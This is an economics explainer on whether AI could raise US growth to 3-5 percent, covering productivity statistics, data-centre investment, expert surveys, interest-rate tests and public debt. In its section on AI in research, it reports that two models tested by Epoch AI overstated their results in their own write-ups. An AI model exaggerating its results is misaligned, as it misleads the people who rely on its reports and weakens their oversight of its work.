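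Both sets of figures since 2023 use the same San Francisco Fed data. The higher ones are almost three months newer, so they may reflect the annual September revision of the national accounts. Neither set shows TFP growth speeding up much. Li's 0.7 percent is slightly above the rate from 2005 to 2022, while Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's 1.2 percent is close to their averages for the past ten years and for the full historical sample.

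### Why labour productivity and TFP diverge

Most of the recent growth in labour productivity comes from sources other than TFP. According to Li, more investment and heavier use of existing capacity contributed 1.3 of the 2.5 points of annual growth since 2023, nearly twice as much as before. TFP contributed 0.7 points, and changes in the workforce, such as more skill or experience, contributed the remaining 0.5. Heavier use of capacity can't raise growth for long, because there is a limit to how hard a firm can run its machines.

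AI might also lower measured TFP before raising it. Firms that adopt it have to train people and reorganise work. The statistics count the hours this takes but mostly leave out the skills and methods that result, so the firms appear less productive until the changes raise output. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. In Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's model, a technology that could permanently raise productivity by 1 percent at first lowers measured TFP by about 0.4 percent.

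Weak TFP growth could therefore mean either that a successful transformation is in its early stage or that AI is achieving very little. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan also simulate the second case, in which firms prepare for gains that never arrive, then cut investment, and the economy falls into a slump.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates the chance that a period of fast productivity growth has begun, using a statistical model that sorts history into fast and slow periods. For the end of 2025, the estimate was 57 percent based on labour productivity but only 21 percent based on total factor productivity (TFP). The model also gives mixed signals when it uses data only up to 1997, although the revival that began around 1995 was already well under way.

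Productivity surged in 2020, during the pandemic, then fell back to its old trend as the economy reopened, according to San Francisco Fed (2024). A forecast based on the latest year or two of data would therefore have been too high in 2021, whereas in 1997 it would have been too low.

The timing also suggests that AI did not cause most of the recent pickup in productivity. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the pickup probably reflects changes that came before generative AI spread. BLS dates the improvement from 2019, so ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, cannot explain the early part.

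The euro area and Japan have seen no comparable improvement. Under the same assumptions about hours as before, output per hour is growing by about 1 percent a year in the euro area and 1.4 percent in Japan, less than half the rate needed for total growth of 3 percent. These are rough calculations from growth forecasts, but no plausible error would close the gap.

### Growth from building AI

Most of AI's visible effect on the US economy so far comes from building and equipping data centres. The country spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres, computers and communications equipment, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that the boom in this spending has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

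The reason is imports, which statisticians subtract when they add up GDP from spending:

$$\text{GDP} = \text{consumption} + \text{investment} + \text{government spending} + \text{exports} - \text{imports}$$

If a company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, which leaves American GDP unchanged. Only work done in the United States, such as constructing the data centre, adds to GDP. Furman calculates that by the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. He assumes that 75 percent of it went on imports, including about 90 percent of spending on computers but only 10 percent of spending on construction. On that assumption, imports offset about 1 percentage point of the 1.3.

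Rising share prices have added about as much to GDP as the data centres have. As AI companies became more valuable, their shareholders felt richer and spent more. Furman puts the combined effect at 0.6 percent of GDP. Both estimates come from the Federal Reserve's main economic model, and both measure an increase in the level of GDP rather than in its annual growth rate. The data-centre boom began in mid-2024, so 0.6 percent works out at less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year.

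Some estimates are much higher, including one from Furman himself. Fortune (2025) reported his calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. He divided the increase in this investment by the increase in GDP, without subtracting imports. The result also doesn't mean the economy would have stood still without AI. Furman pointed out at the time that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other industries would have grown more.

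There are signs of such crowding out. Furman finds that private investment other than data centres and their equipment has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP since 2023–24. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) describes weaker housing investment as offsetting the data-centre boom's effect on interest rates.

Furman notes that trade data suggest the import share could be higher than 75 percent, which would make the effect on GDP even smaller. But The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* argues that official data miss some of the investment by the five largest data-centre builders, and that GDP in 2025 was about 0.4 percent higher than reported. This could happen if customs records captured imported servers that the investment figures missed, because statisticians would then subtract imports they had never counted as investment. Even so, correcting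 an error of that size would raise growth by only a few tenths of a percentage point a year for a short time.

Furman's estimates suggest that the building boom would not lift growth into Clark's range by itself. Data-centre investment adds to growth only while it is rising as a share of GDP. If spending stays at the level it should reach by the end of 2026, Furman expects it to have raised GDP by 0.45 percent by the end of 2028. If it keeps rising by half a percent of GDP a year, the effect reaches 0.7 percent, or less than 0.2 points of extra growth a year. To reach Clark's range, the United States would need growth 1.2 points above its official baseline.

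This rise could continue. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year.

Some of the growth that the United States loses to imported equipment goes to the countries that make it. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) lists South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore among the winners because their export prices have risen faster than their import prices. But the gains are concentrated in a few firms. Five firms earned 43 percent of South Korea's export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27 percent two years earlier.

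### What the fall in AI shares implies

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, closed about 12 percent below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, November 2026). The index was slightly lower on 4 December.

This has probably cost the economy little so far. In Furman's figures, the seven companies most involved in the buildout have more than tripled in value since ChatGPT's release, so a 12 percent fall in their shares would erase less than a fifth of the gain. He estimates that the stock market accounts for about 0.3 percent of GDP, and losing a fifth of that would lower GDP by about 0.06 percent.

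If the data-centre boom ended and all the AI stock gains disappeared, the Fed's model implies that American growth would be about half a point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. Growth in 2027 would fall from the OECD's forecast of 2.4 percent to about 1.9 percent, well short of a recession.

However, the model assumes that the effects of a fall are roughly equal and opposite to those of a rise, which may understate the harm from a fall. AI companies increasingly borrow to build. They raised $243 billion in bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, who warn that a drop in share prices could make credit scarcer and reduce investment.

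A stock market fall is weak evidence of whether AI makes workers more productive. A data centre keeps running even if its owner's shares halve, and railways and fibre-optic cables stayed in use after the investors who overpaid for them lost money.

### Growth from using AI

Productivity gains from using AI would matter much more for long-run growth, but they are harder to find. Furman calls the signs of them "debatable and not large". According to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, a Chinese business news report (Feng, 2026), he estimated in July that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. That is less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

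Furman is still optimistic. He expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, though not to the 10 percent some people in Silicon Valley hope for. If his 2.5 percent refers to business productivity and hours grow by 0.3 percent a year, total US growth would be only about 2.2 percent.

*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using AI by late 2024, a faster uptake than that of personal computers or the internet at the same stage. But most users rely on it for only a small part of their work. Bick, Blandin and Deming asked American workers in November 2024 how much time generative AI had saved them in the previous week. Users reported saving 5.4 percent of their hours, or about two hours in a forty-hour week. Across all workers, including those who did not use it, the saving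 was 1.4 percent of hours.

If workers had turned all of that time into extra output, productivity would have been about 1.4 percent higher after two years, but some presumably took longer breaks instead. These are also workers' own estimates of their time, so they share some weaknesses with the estimates from Claude conversations behind Anthropic's figure of 1.8 points a year.

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for a 2026 paper. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. More than 80 percent of the firms had seen no effect from AI on productivity or employment in the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or slightly less than half a percentage point a year.

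*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of American executives, also finds that AI use is widespread but shallow. The executives think AI has raised productivity by more than the measured gains. A column on the survey from RIETI, a Japanese research institute, adds that most firms rent their AI from other companies instead of investing in their own. AI capital is therefore accumulating mainly at the companies that run the data centres.

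Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet benefited, so their productivity has fallen. Most have not really started. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use it well and gained a lot. If that tenth were of average size and had become 10 percent more productive, productivity across the economy would rise by about 1 percent, minus the losses at the firms still experimenting. This plausibly explains why AI can be impressive in particular companies and barely visible in national statistics. It also leaves a lot of room for growth as other firms learn to use AI, even if the technology stopped improving.

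The gap in AI use between American and European workers probably explains little of the difference in their productivity so far, because American gains from AI have been small. The gap could matter more as those gains grow.

### Evidence from industries

If AI is raising productivity, productivity should be growing faster in the industries that use it most. This seems to be happening in one of them, the information sector. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that since generative AI appeared, the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole.

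Across industries the pattern is weaker. Li compares how much each industry contributed to productivity growth in 2024–2025 and in 2006–2019. AI use is highest in professional services, information, finance and education, but of these, only professional services increased its contribution by more than other industries did. The information sector's contribution did not grow faster, which is hard to reconcile with the St. Louis Fed's result. The two comparisons cover different periods, which may partly explain the difference.

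In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sort industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, but that was already true before generative AI, and the gap has not clearly widened. They suggest watching for a wider gap as an early sign of AI's effect.

Researchers at BEA, which compiles the US national accounts, reached a more positive result. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) find that AI raises productivity in their main model, but the result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

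The clearest gains are in individual tasks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship across the economy, but did find productivity gains of about 30 percent in customer support and software development. Weak links, such as a security review of new software, can keep these gains from reaching the whole company.

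Comparisons between countries suggest a slightly larger effect from AI. Aldasoro and colleagues find that countries better prepared for AI in 2023 had faster productivity growth over the next two years. Other differences between the countries could explain this, as with Gambacorta and colleagues' study.

### What GDP leaves out

Some of AI's benefits do not appear in GDP. If someone uses a free chatbot to understand a medical letter or plan a holiday, no money changes hands, so the benefit is not counted. GDP can even fall when someone drafts a simple contract with AI instead of paying a lawyer $500, because they get the contract and keep the money, but measured spending on legal services is $500 lower.

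Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites studies that found substantial benefits of this kind to households from earlier technologies, namely online shopping and good internet access. For free use of AI to equal 1 percent of GDP, it would have to be worth roughly $1,200 a year to each of the about 270 million adults in the United States. To add a percentage point to growth every year, its value would have to rise by that much every year. Governments also can't tax these benefits to pay their debts.

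AI that firms pay for is also hard to trace because the US national accounts have no separate line for it. When a bank buys an AI service, the spending counts as one of the bank's costs, and any benefit appears in the output of banking. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort the result. Suppose AI lets an accounting firm do the same work and charge 20 percent less for it. The firm's revenue falls by 20 percent, and unless the official price index records the full price cut, the firm appears to have produced less.

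Software prices have risen recently, which Carollo and colleagues think may partly reflect new AI features. If the price index counts improvements in quality as price increases, measured real output will again be too low.

Unmeasured training and reorganisation may be the largest source of error in the growth figures. If American firms now devote an extra 1 percent of GDP to working out how to use AI, and the national accounts leave it out, true output is 1 percent higher than reported. If that gap built up over three years, true growth would be about 0.3 points a year higher than reported. Errors of this size could hide a useful contribution from AI, but total growth of 4 or 5 percent would be very hard to miss.

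### AI in research

Growth could exceed Clark's range if AI greatly speeds up invention or takes over physical work. The evidence on research is mixed. AI has recently solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Carollo and colleagues mention the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was solved in November with AI's help.

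Results are much weaker in AI research, which bears more directly on growth. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Both failed despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

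The difference makes sense because a proof is either correct or not, and a computer can check it in minutes, so a model can try an enormous number of ideas at little cost. Someone inventing a training method has to choose which experiments to run, pay for each one and judge whether a small improvement is real. Most industrial research is more like inventing a training method. Acemoglu's doubts about tasks with no clear measure of success therefore still partly apply to research, although the mathematical results show how quickly AI can advance where success is easy to check.

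A test of two models on one task cannot establish how much AI speeds up research in practice, where people choose the direction and AI does much of the work. More useful evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who found that the feedback loop in AI research was still too weak to be explosive. Any effect on the wider economy would come later, because discoveries can raise TFP only after firms turn them into products.

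### Robots, driverless cars and factories

Driverless cars have come further than Clark's March 2025 example suggested. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, provided around 15 million rides in 2025, and paying passengers in several American cities can now travel without a driver. The service is still a tiny part of transport, and Waymo took well over a decade to develop it, which supports Clark's point about the thousands of small problems in the physical world.

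The national figures show no sign yet of the automated factories that would prove Clark's estimate too low. American manufacturing output was 0.8 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and output per hour fell 0.1 percent, according to BLS. Since the end of 2019, manufacturing productivity has grown 0.3 percent a year.

American companies also aren't building many new factories for robots to run. According to Furman's figures, spending on factory construction fell by 22 percent over the past year after adjusting for costs, and spending on warehouses fell by 13 percent. If machines were starting to multiply physical capacity in the United States, manufacturing output and factory construction should show it early, but output is barely growing and construction is shrinking. However, factories elsewhere, particularly in China, could automate first, and robots could spread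 through existing buildings before anyone needs new ones.

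## What experts, AI insiders and markets expect

Economists and AI experts mostly expect the US economy to grow by about 2.5 percent a year for the rest of this decade, slightly below Clark's range. They expect growth within his range only if AI progresses very fast. Some people who build AI think 10 percent or more is possible. Interest rates suggest that investors don't expect anything like that soon, but they are much weaker evidence of whether investors expect 2 percent or 4.

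### The main survey

The most detailed evidence on expert opinion comes from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Answering the questions took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

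Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 121 are in the final sample. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary calls the participants "leading economists", but only two came from the group of famous economists, such as Nobel laureates, and 63 percent had never published in one of the top five journals. Most specialized in growth and technology, which is arguably more useful here than prominence.

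Each participant gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by 2030, and forecast growth in each. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability | Economists' median US growth, 2025–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | 38.6% | 2.0% |
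| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; driverless taxis that go anywhere people can drive | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days; robots that can help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% |

The other groups gave similar probabilities. Superforecasters put the rapid scenario at 12.6 percent and the public at 18.1 percent.

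The next table gives median growth forecasts, first overall and then for the rapid scenario. The last column gives the range from the median respondent's 10th percentile to the median respondent's 90th.

| | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid | Range for 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
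| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Clark's estimate was for about 2035. A straight line between the forecasts for the two periods puts growth that year at 2.5 percent based on economists' forecasts and 2.7 percent based on AI experts'. In the rapid scenario, the figures are 3.4 and 4.3 percent. Clark's range is therefore roughly what both groups expect in a scenario they consider unlikely.

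They don't rule it out in general, however. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' probability distributions, the middle 80 percent of outcomes for 2025–29 ran from 0.7 to 4.6 percent. That implies a little over a one-in-three chance of growth of at least 3 percent, and around a 6 percent chance of 5 percent or more. In the rapid scenario, the chance of growth of 5 percent or more is between a fifth and a quarter. Some AI experts went well above 10 percent.

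In the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecasts are for output per hour to grow by 4.0 percent a year in the late 2040s and GDP by only 3.5 percent. If the two medians are consistent, hours worked would fall by about half a percent a year, in line with the economists' expectation that many people will leave the workforce.

Their written explanations mostly repeated the arguments from history and growth theory about slow adoption and bottlenecks, but also cited ageing populations and trade wars, which could offset some of the gains from AI. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

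### Anchoring on past growth

The survey prominently displayed historical growth, and Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to it. Every group's central forecast for 2025–29 was within 0.1 percentage points of the latest five-year average, 2.4 percent.

If so, anchoring may have made the central forecast too high. The 2.4 percent average for 2021 to 2025 includes the recovery from the pandemic. Karger and colleagues put the typical official or private forecast lower, at 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. The economists also forecast 2.0 percent if AI progress is slow. Their overall forecast is 2.5 percent, so the chance of faster progress adds about half a point, which is also Cowen's estimate of AI's contribution.

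Anchoring is a bigger concern in the rapid scenario, which has little historical precedent. In that scenario AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work by 2030, yet the median economist expects growth of only 3.5 percent almost twenty years later. Slow adoption alone can hardly explain such low growth. Some essential work would also have to remain very hard to automate, or people would have to work much less in response.

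A separate panel of experts, surveyed in February 2026, gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made similar economic forecasts. This is only weak evidence of anchoring, because economists expect growth to be just 1.3 points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one should therefore raise their forecast by only 0.13 points.

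The wording of a survey can also push answers up. In 2023 the Centre for Macroeconomics asked European economists how AI would affect global growth over the next decade, and 64 percent said growth would rise to 4 to 6 percent. But *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reports that many added that they expected a smaller increase.

### What AI insiders expect

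Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and co-founded it with Clark, is much more optimistic about growth than Clark. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios about a possible future in which the economy grows by 10 percent a year while a fifth of people have no job. He wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible. He gave no date for either figure, so neither can be compared directly with Clark's estimate for 2035.

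The best-known higher number is Epoch AI's 30 percent a year by 2035. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years, according to Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. He thinks growth that fast will take longer to arrive, and he has doubts about the model. In their review, he and Besiroglu gave explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100, provided that someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

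Leaders of AI companies know more than outsiders about the next generation of models, but they also have investors to attract. Their forecasts aren't typical of people who work on AI. The median AI expert in the survey expects growth of 3.0 percent in the late 2040s. But the sample included only 27 industry employees, and people who expect the world to change completely within five years may be less willing to spend eight hours on a questionnaire about 2050.

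Cunningham's collection has 14 published estimates of AI's effect on growth, from 0.07 points a year (Acemoglu) to 30 (Epoch AI). Half of them lie entirely below one point. Those for Europe are especially low, at about 0.3 points a year for the euro area (economists writing for the European Central Bank) and 0.2 for Europe (the International Monetary Fund). Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Baily's optimistic estimate of 2.8 points would take US growth to about 4.5 percent. They assume that AI makes mental work 30 percent more productive over ten years, and that the resulting innovation permanently raises growth by another point a year.

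The collection's main column is for extra growth, but Korinek and Suh's 18 percent and Epoch AI's 30 percent are total growth. The difference hardly matters for numbers that large, but it would matter a lot for Clark's 3 to 5 percent, which was also a total. If his figure were entered as extra growth, on top of the 1.7 percent a year expected without AI, it would imply total growth of 4.7 to 6.7 percent.

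### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

Cunningham argues that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. This fits many of the estimates he collected. For example, Acemoglu assumes that AI's abilities stay close to those of early language models, while Korinek and Suh assume AI that can do everything, so their results were bound to differ.

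Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting the variation in economists' forecasts for 2025–29 into four parts. The variation comes from each economist's own uncertainty and from disagreement between economists, and each of these can be about which scenario will happen or how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario.

| Share of total variance | Economists' own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
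|---|---|---|
| Growth within a given scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario happens | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about economics, and the shares are almost the same for the late 2040s. But this result depends on these economists expecting even rapid AI progress to add little to growth. An economist at the lower quartile gives the rapid scenario a 7 percent chance, and one at the upper quartile gives it 20 percent. If rapid progress adds 1.3 points to growth, that gap changes their overall forecasts by less than 0.2 points. Their growth forecasts within the rapid scenario differ much more, with the middle half running from 2.9 to 4.5 percent. For someone who expects rapid progress to lead to 30 percent growth, the same gap in probabilities would change the overall forecast by almost 4 points.

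The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists who agree about 2030 may imagine very different AI in 2045, and the calculation would count that difference as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues note that people may have interpreted the scenarios differently. Those who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

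Even so, Cunningham's claim is too strong. The AI experts and economists in the survey gave almost the same probability to moderate or rapid progress (62 and 61 percent), but the AI experts expected much faster growth by the late 2040s in the rapid scenario. Growth models also differ in how much growth they predict from a given amount of automation. Epoch AI's researchers say growth could exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of useful tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model, AI that did half of all paid work perfectly would make the economy only a fifth larger in total.

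### The interest-rate test

Survey respondents lose nothing if their forecasts are wrong, but investors can lose a lot. Chow and colleagues therefore propose using long-term interest rates to find out whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them a higher return. The standard formula is

$$r = \rho + \eta g$$

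where $r$ is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, and $g$ is growth in consumption per person. As in Korinek and Suh's model, $\rho$ is impatience and $\eta$ the reluctance to postpone consumption.

Suppose someone consumes $100 of goods this year and expects to consume $130 next year. If $\eta$ is 1, an extra dollar loses value in proportion to how much the person already consumes, so next year's dollar is worth $1/1.3$, or 77 cents, today. Impatience of 1 percent lowers that to 76 cents. To give up a dollar now, the person would want $1.31 next year, a real interest rate of 31 percent. If consumption grew by 1 percent instead, the rate would be 2 percent.

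The test also applies to investors who expect AI to kill everyone, since they have no reason to save either. Share prices are harder to interpret because fast growth could raise them but extinction would make shares worthless.

Growth in Clark's range would have a far smaller effect. A bond's yield reflects the whole period until it matures, so faster growth in 2035 affects a thirty-year bond more than a ten-year one. If $\eta$ is 1 and US growth rises steadily from 1.8 percent to 3 percent over ten years and then stays there, with population growth unchanged, the ten-year real yield rises by 0.6 points and the thirty-year yield by 1 point. If growth rises to 5 percent instead, the yields rise by 1.6 and 2.7 points. Economists usually put $\eta$ between 0.5 and 5, so the effects could be anywhere from half to five times as large.

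Chow and colleagues find that higher real yields have been followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. The data cover only a few decades, so there are few independent observations. Earlier studies found a weak or negative relationship, but many used short-term rates, which central banks often move for reasons other than long-term growth.

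### What yields imply now

The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields directly measure real interest rates. The ten-year real yield was 2.91 percent on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). It was 2.06 percent in July 2025, and its long-term average is 0.99 percent, according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026). The thirty-year real yield was about 2.95 percent in late September 2026, which Kotok describes in *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026) as close to a level last seen 25 years ago.

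Expected growth almost certainly explains much less than the full increase in yields since July 2025, which is about 0.85 points. Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because investors expect faster growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). A fifth of the increase since July 2025 would be less than 0.2 points. If expected growth explained all of it, investors would now expect growth to reach somewhere near Clark's bear case.

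ING considers inflation and government deficits more important. Inflation is probably not the main reason, since *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) finds that most of the rise in ten-year yields since February has been in real yields. Borrowing is a better explanation. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links the rise in real borrowing costs across major economies to bond sales by both governments and AI companies. Borrowing to build data centres pushes up interest rates even if they never make the country richer.

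Economist Robin Brooks thinks government deficits are mostly to blame for rising yields. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, Brooks (2026) argues that companies are borrowing far less relative to their savings than during the technology boom of the early 2000s, while the government's deficit is unusually large. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) found that yields barely moved when AI shares fell in early November, though they should have fallen too if AI had been driving them up. However, one week is a short test, and investors may have become less confident about AI companies' profits without changing their growth expectations.

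Yields are still far below the 31 percent in the example. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin said that the test is evidence against growth of 10 to 30 percent soon, but that even growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect from interest rates.

The test also can't exclude a modest chance of explosive growth. Suppose investors think there is a 10 percent chance that everyone will be so rich in thirty years that an extra dollar is worth almost nothing. A thirty-year bond is then worth about 10 percent less to them, which raises its annual yield by only 0.35 percentage points. A 50 percent chance would raise it by 2.3 points. Current yields therefore suggest that investors aren't confident of an AI-driven explosion within thirty years, though they may still take the possibility seriously.

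### Objections to the test

Investors could be wrong. When they first published the argument, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would arrive. The test can work even if ordinary savers ignore AI, provided that professional investors pay attention to it. But few professionals can hold a bet on growth in 2045 until other investors come to agree.

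Investors might also expect fast growth but be so unsure of it that they save more in case it disappoints, which lowers interest rates. If $\eta$ is 1, uncertainty of 2 percentage points either way about average growth over thirty years lowers the yield on a thirty-year bond by about 0.6 points. This could hide much of the rise in yields expected under Clark's bear case, but not the rise expected if investors were confident of 30 percent growth.

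Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". Chow and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with new goods. If AI leads to a treatment that adds twenty healthy years to life, people may want to save for it even if they expect to be rich, which could keep rates low. Rates would also stay low if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours, because growth that lifted everyone equally wouldn't make anyone feel less need for money.

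The distribution of the gains may matter most in practice. If AI makes shareholders rich but leaves workers afraid for their jobs, workers save more, and interest rates can fall even though the economy is growing faster. Wealthy shareholders also save much of their extra income, and some of that money goes into government bonds.

### Bond yields when new models come out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested how investors react to AI news by examining US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The simple formula predicts that yields should rise if good news about AI makes investors expect faster growth.

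Yields fell mainly around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner. Andrews and Farboodi checked that the result was not due to any one, two or three releases, and they accounted for other economic news. Yields often started falling before a release, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

In the standard model, the average AI release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.1 points. The first reading is hard to believe because, over 30 releases, it would mean that three years of AI progress had cut expected growth by about 1.5 points a year.

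Two better explanations are the concentration of the gains and the effect of growth on government finances. Faster growth raises tax revenue a lot but spending only slightly, so government debt becomes safer and investors accept a lower yield. Kung and Paron calculate in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of U.S. government debt by $1.3 trillion. On this view, falling yields could be a sign that investors expect faster growth.

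A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), compares open models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep to themselves. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones. One possible explanation is that investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but no study has yet established why yields moved differently.

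Andrews and Farboodi also cite Wachter and Wachter (2026), who infer growth expectations from technology companies' spending on AI and find that it implies high expected GDP growth, with a great deal of uncertainty. But a company may build a data centre without expecting the whole economy to boom. It may only expect to take customers from its rivals, or fear losing its own to them.

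## Effects inside rich countries: public debt, jobs and political stability

Growth of 3 to 5 percent would slow the rise in public debt, but a country in America's position would need growth of at least 4 percent to stop it. Higher interest rates, weaker tax revenue or extra spending could cancel much of the gain. Political stability probably depends less on the growth rate than on who receives the extra income and how many people lose their jobs.

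### How growth affects debt

Economists usually express public debt as a share of GDP, since a larger economy can carry more debt. From one year to the next, the ratio changes according to

$$d_{t+1} = d_t\,\frac{1+i}{(1+g)(1+\pi)} + p$$

where $d$ is debt as a share of GDP, $i$ is the interest rate the government pays, $g$ is growth, $\pi$ is inflation and $p$ is the primary deficit, meaning the deficit before interest payments. For small rates, the yearly change is roughly

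$$\Delta d \approx (i - \pi - g)\,d + p$$

Suppose a country has debt of 100 percent of GDP, a primary deficit of 3 percent of GDP, an interest rate of 4 percent and inflation of 2 percent. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year, interest adds 4 points to the debt-to-GDP ratio each year, while growth and inflation together subtract about 4. The ratio therefore rises by about 3 points, the size of the primary deficit. Each extra point of growth reduces that rise by about one point.

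| Growth | Change in debt in the first year, points of GDP | Debt after ten years, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +3.0 | 130 |
| 3% | +2.0 | 119 |
| 4% | +1.0 | 110 |
| 5% | +0.1 | 101 |

American debt is already about 100 percent of GDP, and CBO expects it to reach 120 percent in 2036. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?*, host Rebecca Patterson says that with a primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP and a real interest rate of 1.4 percent, growth would have to double to about 4 percent and stay there for a decade to keep the debt ratio steady. This matches the standard calculation, in which the growth rate needed is roughly the sum of those two figures when debt is about equal to GDP.

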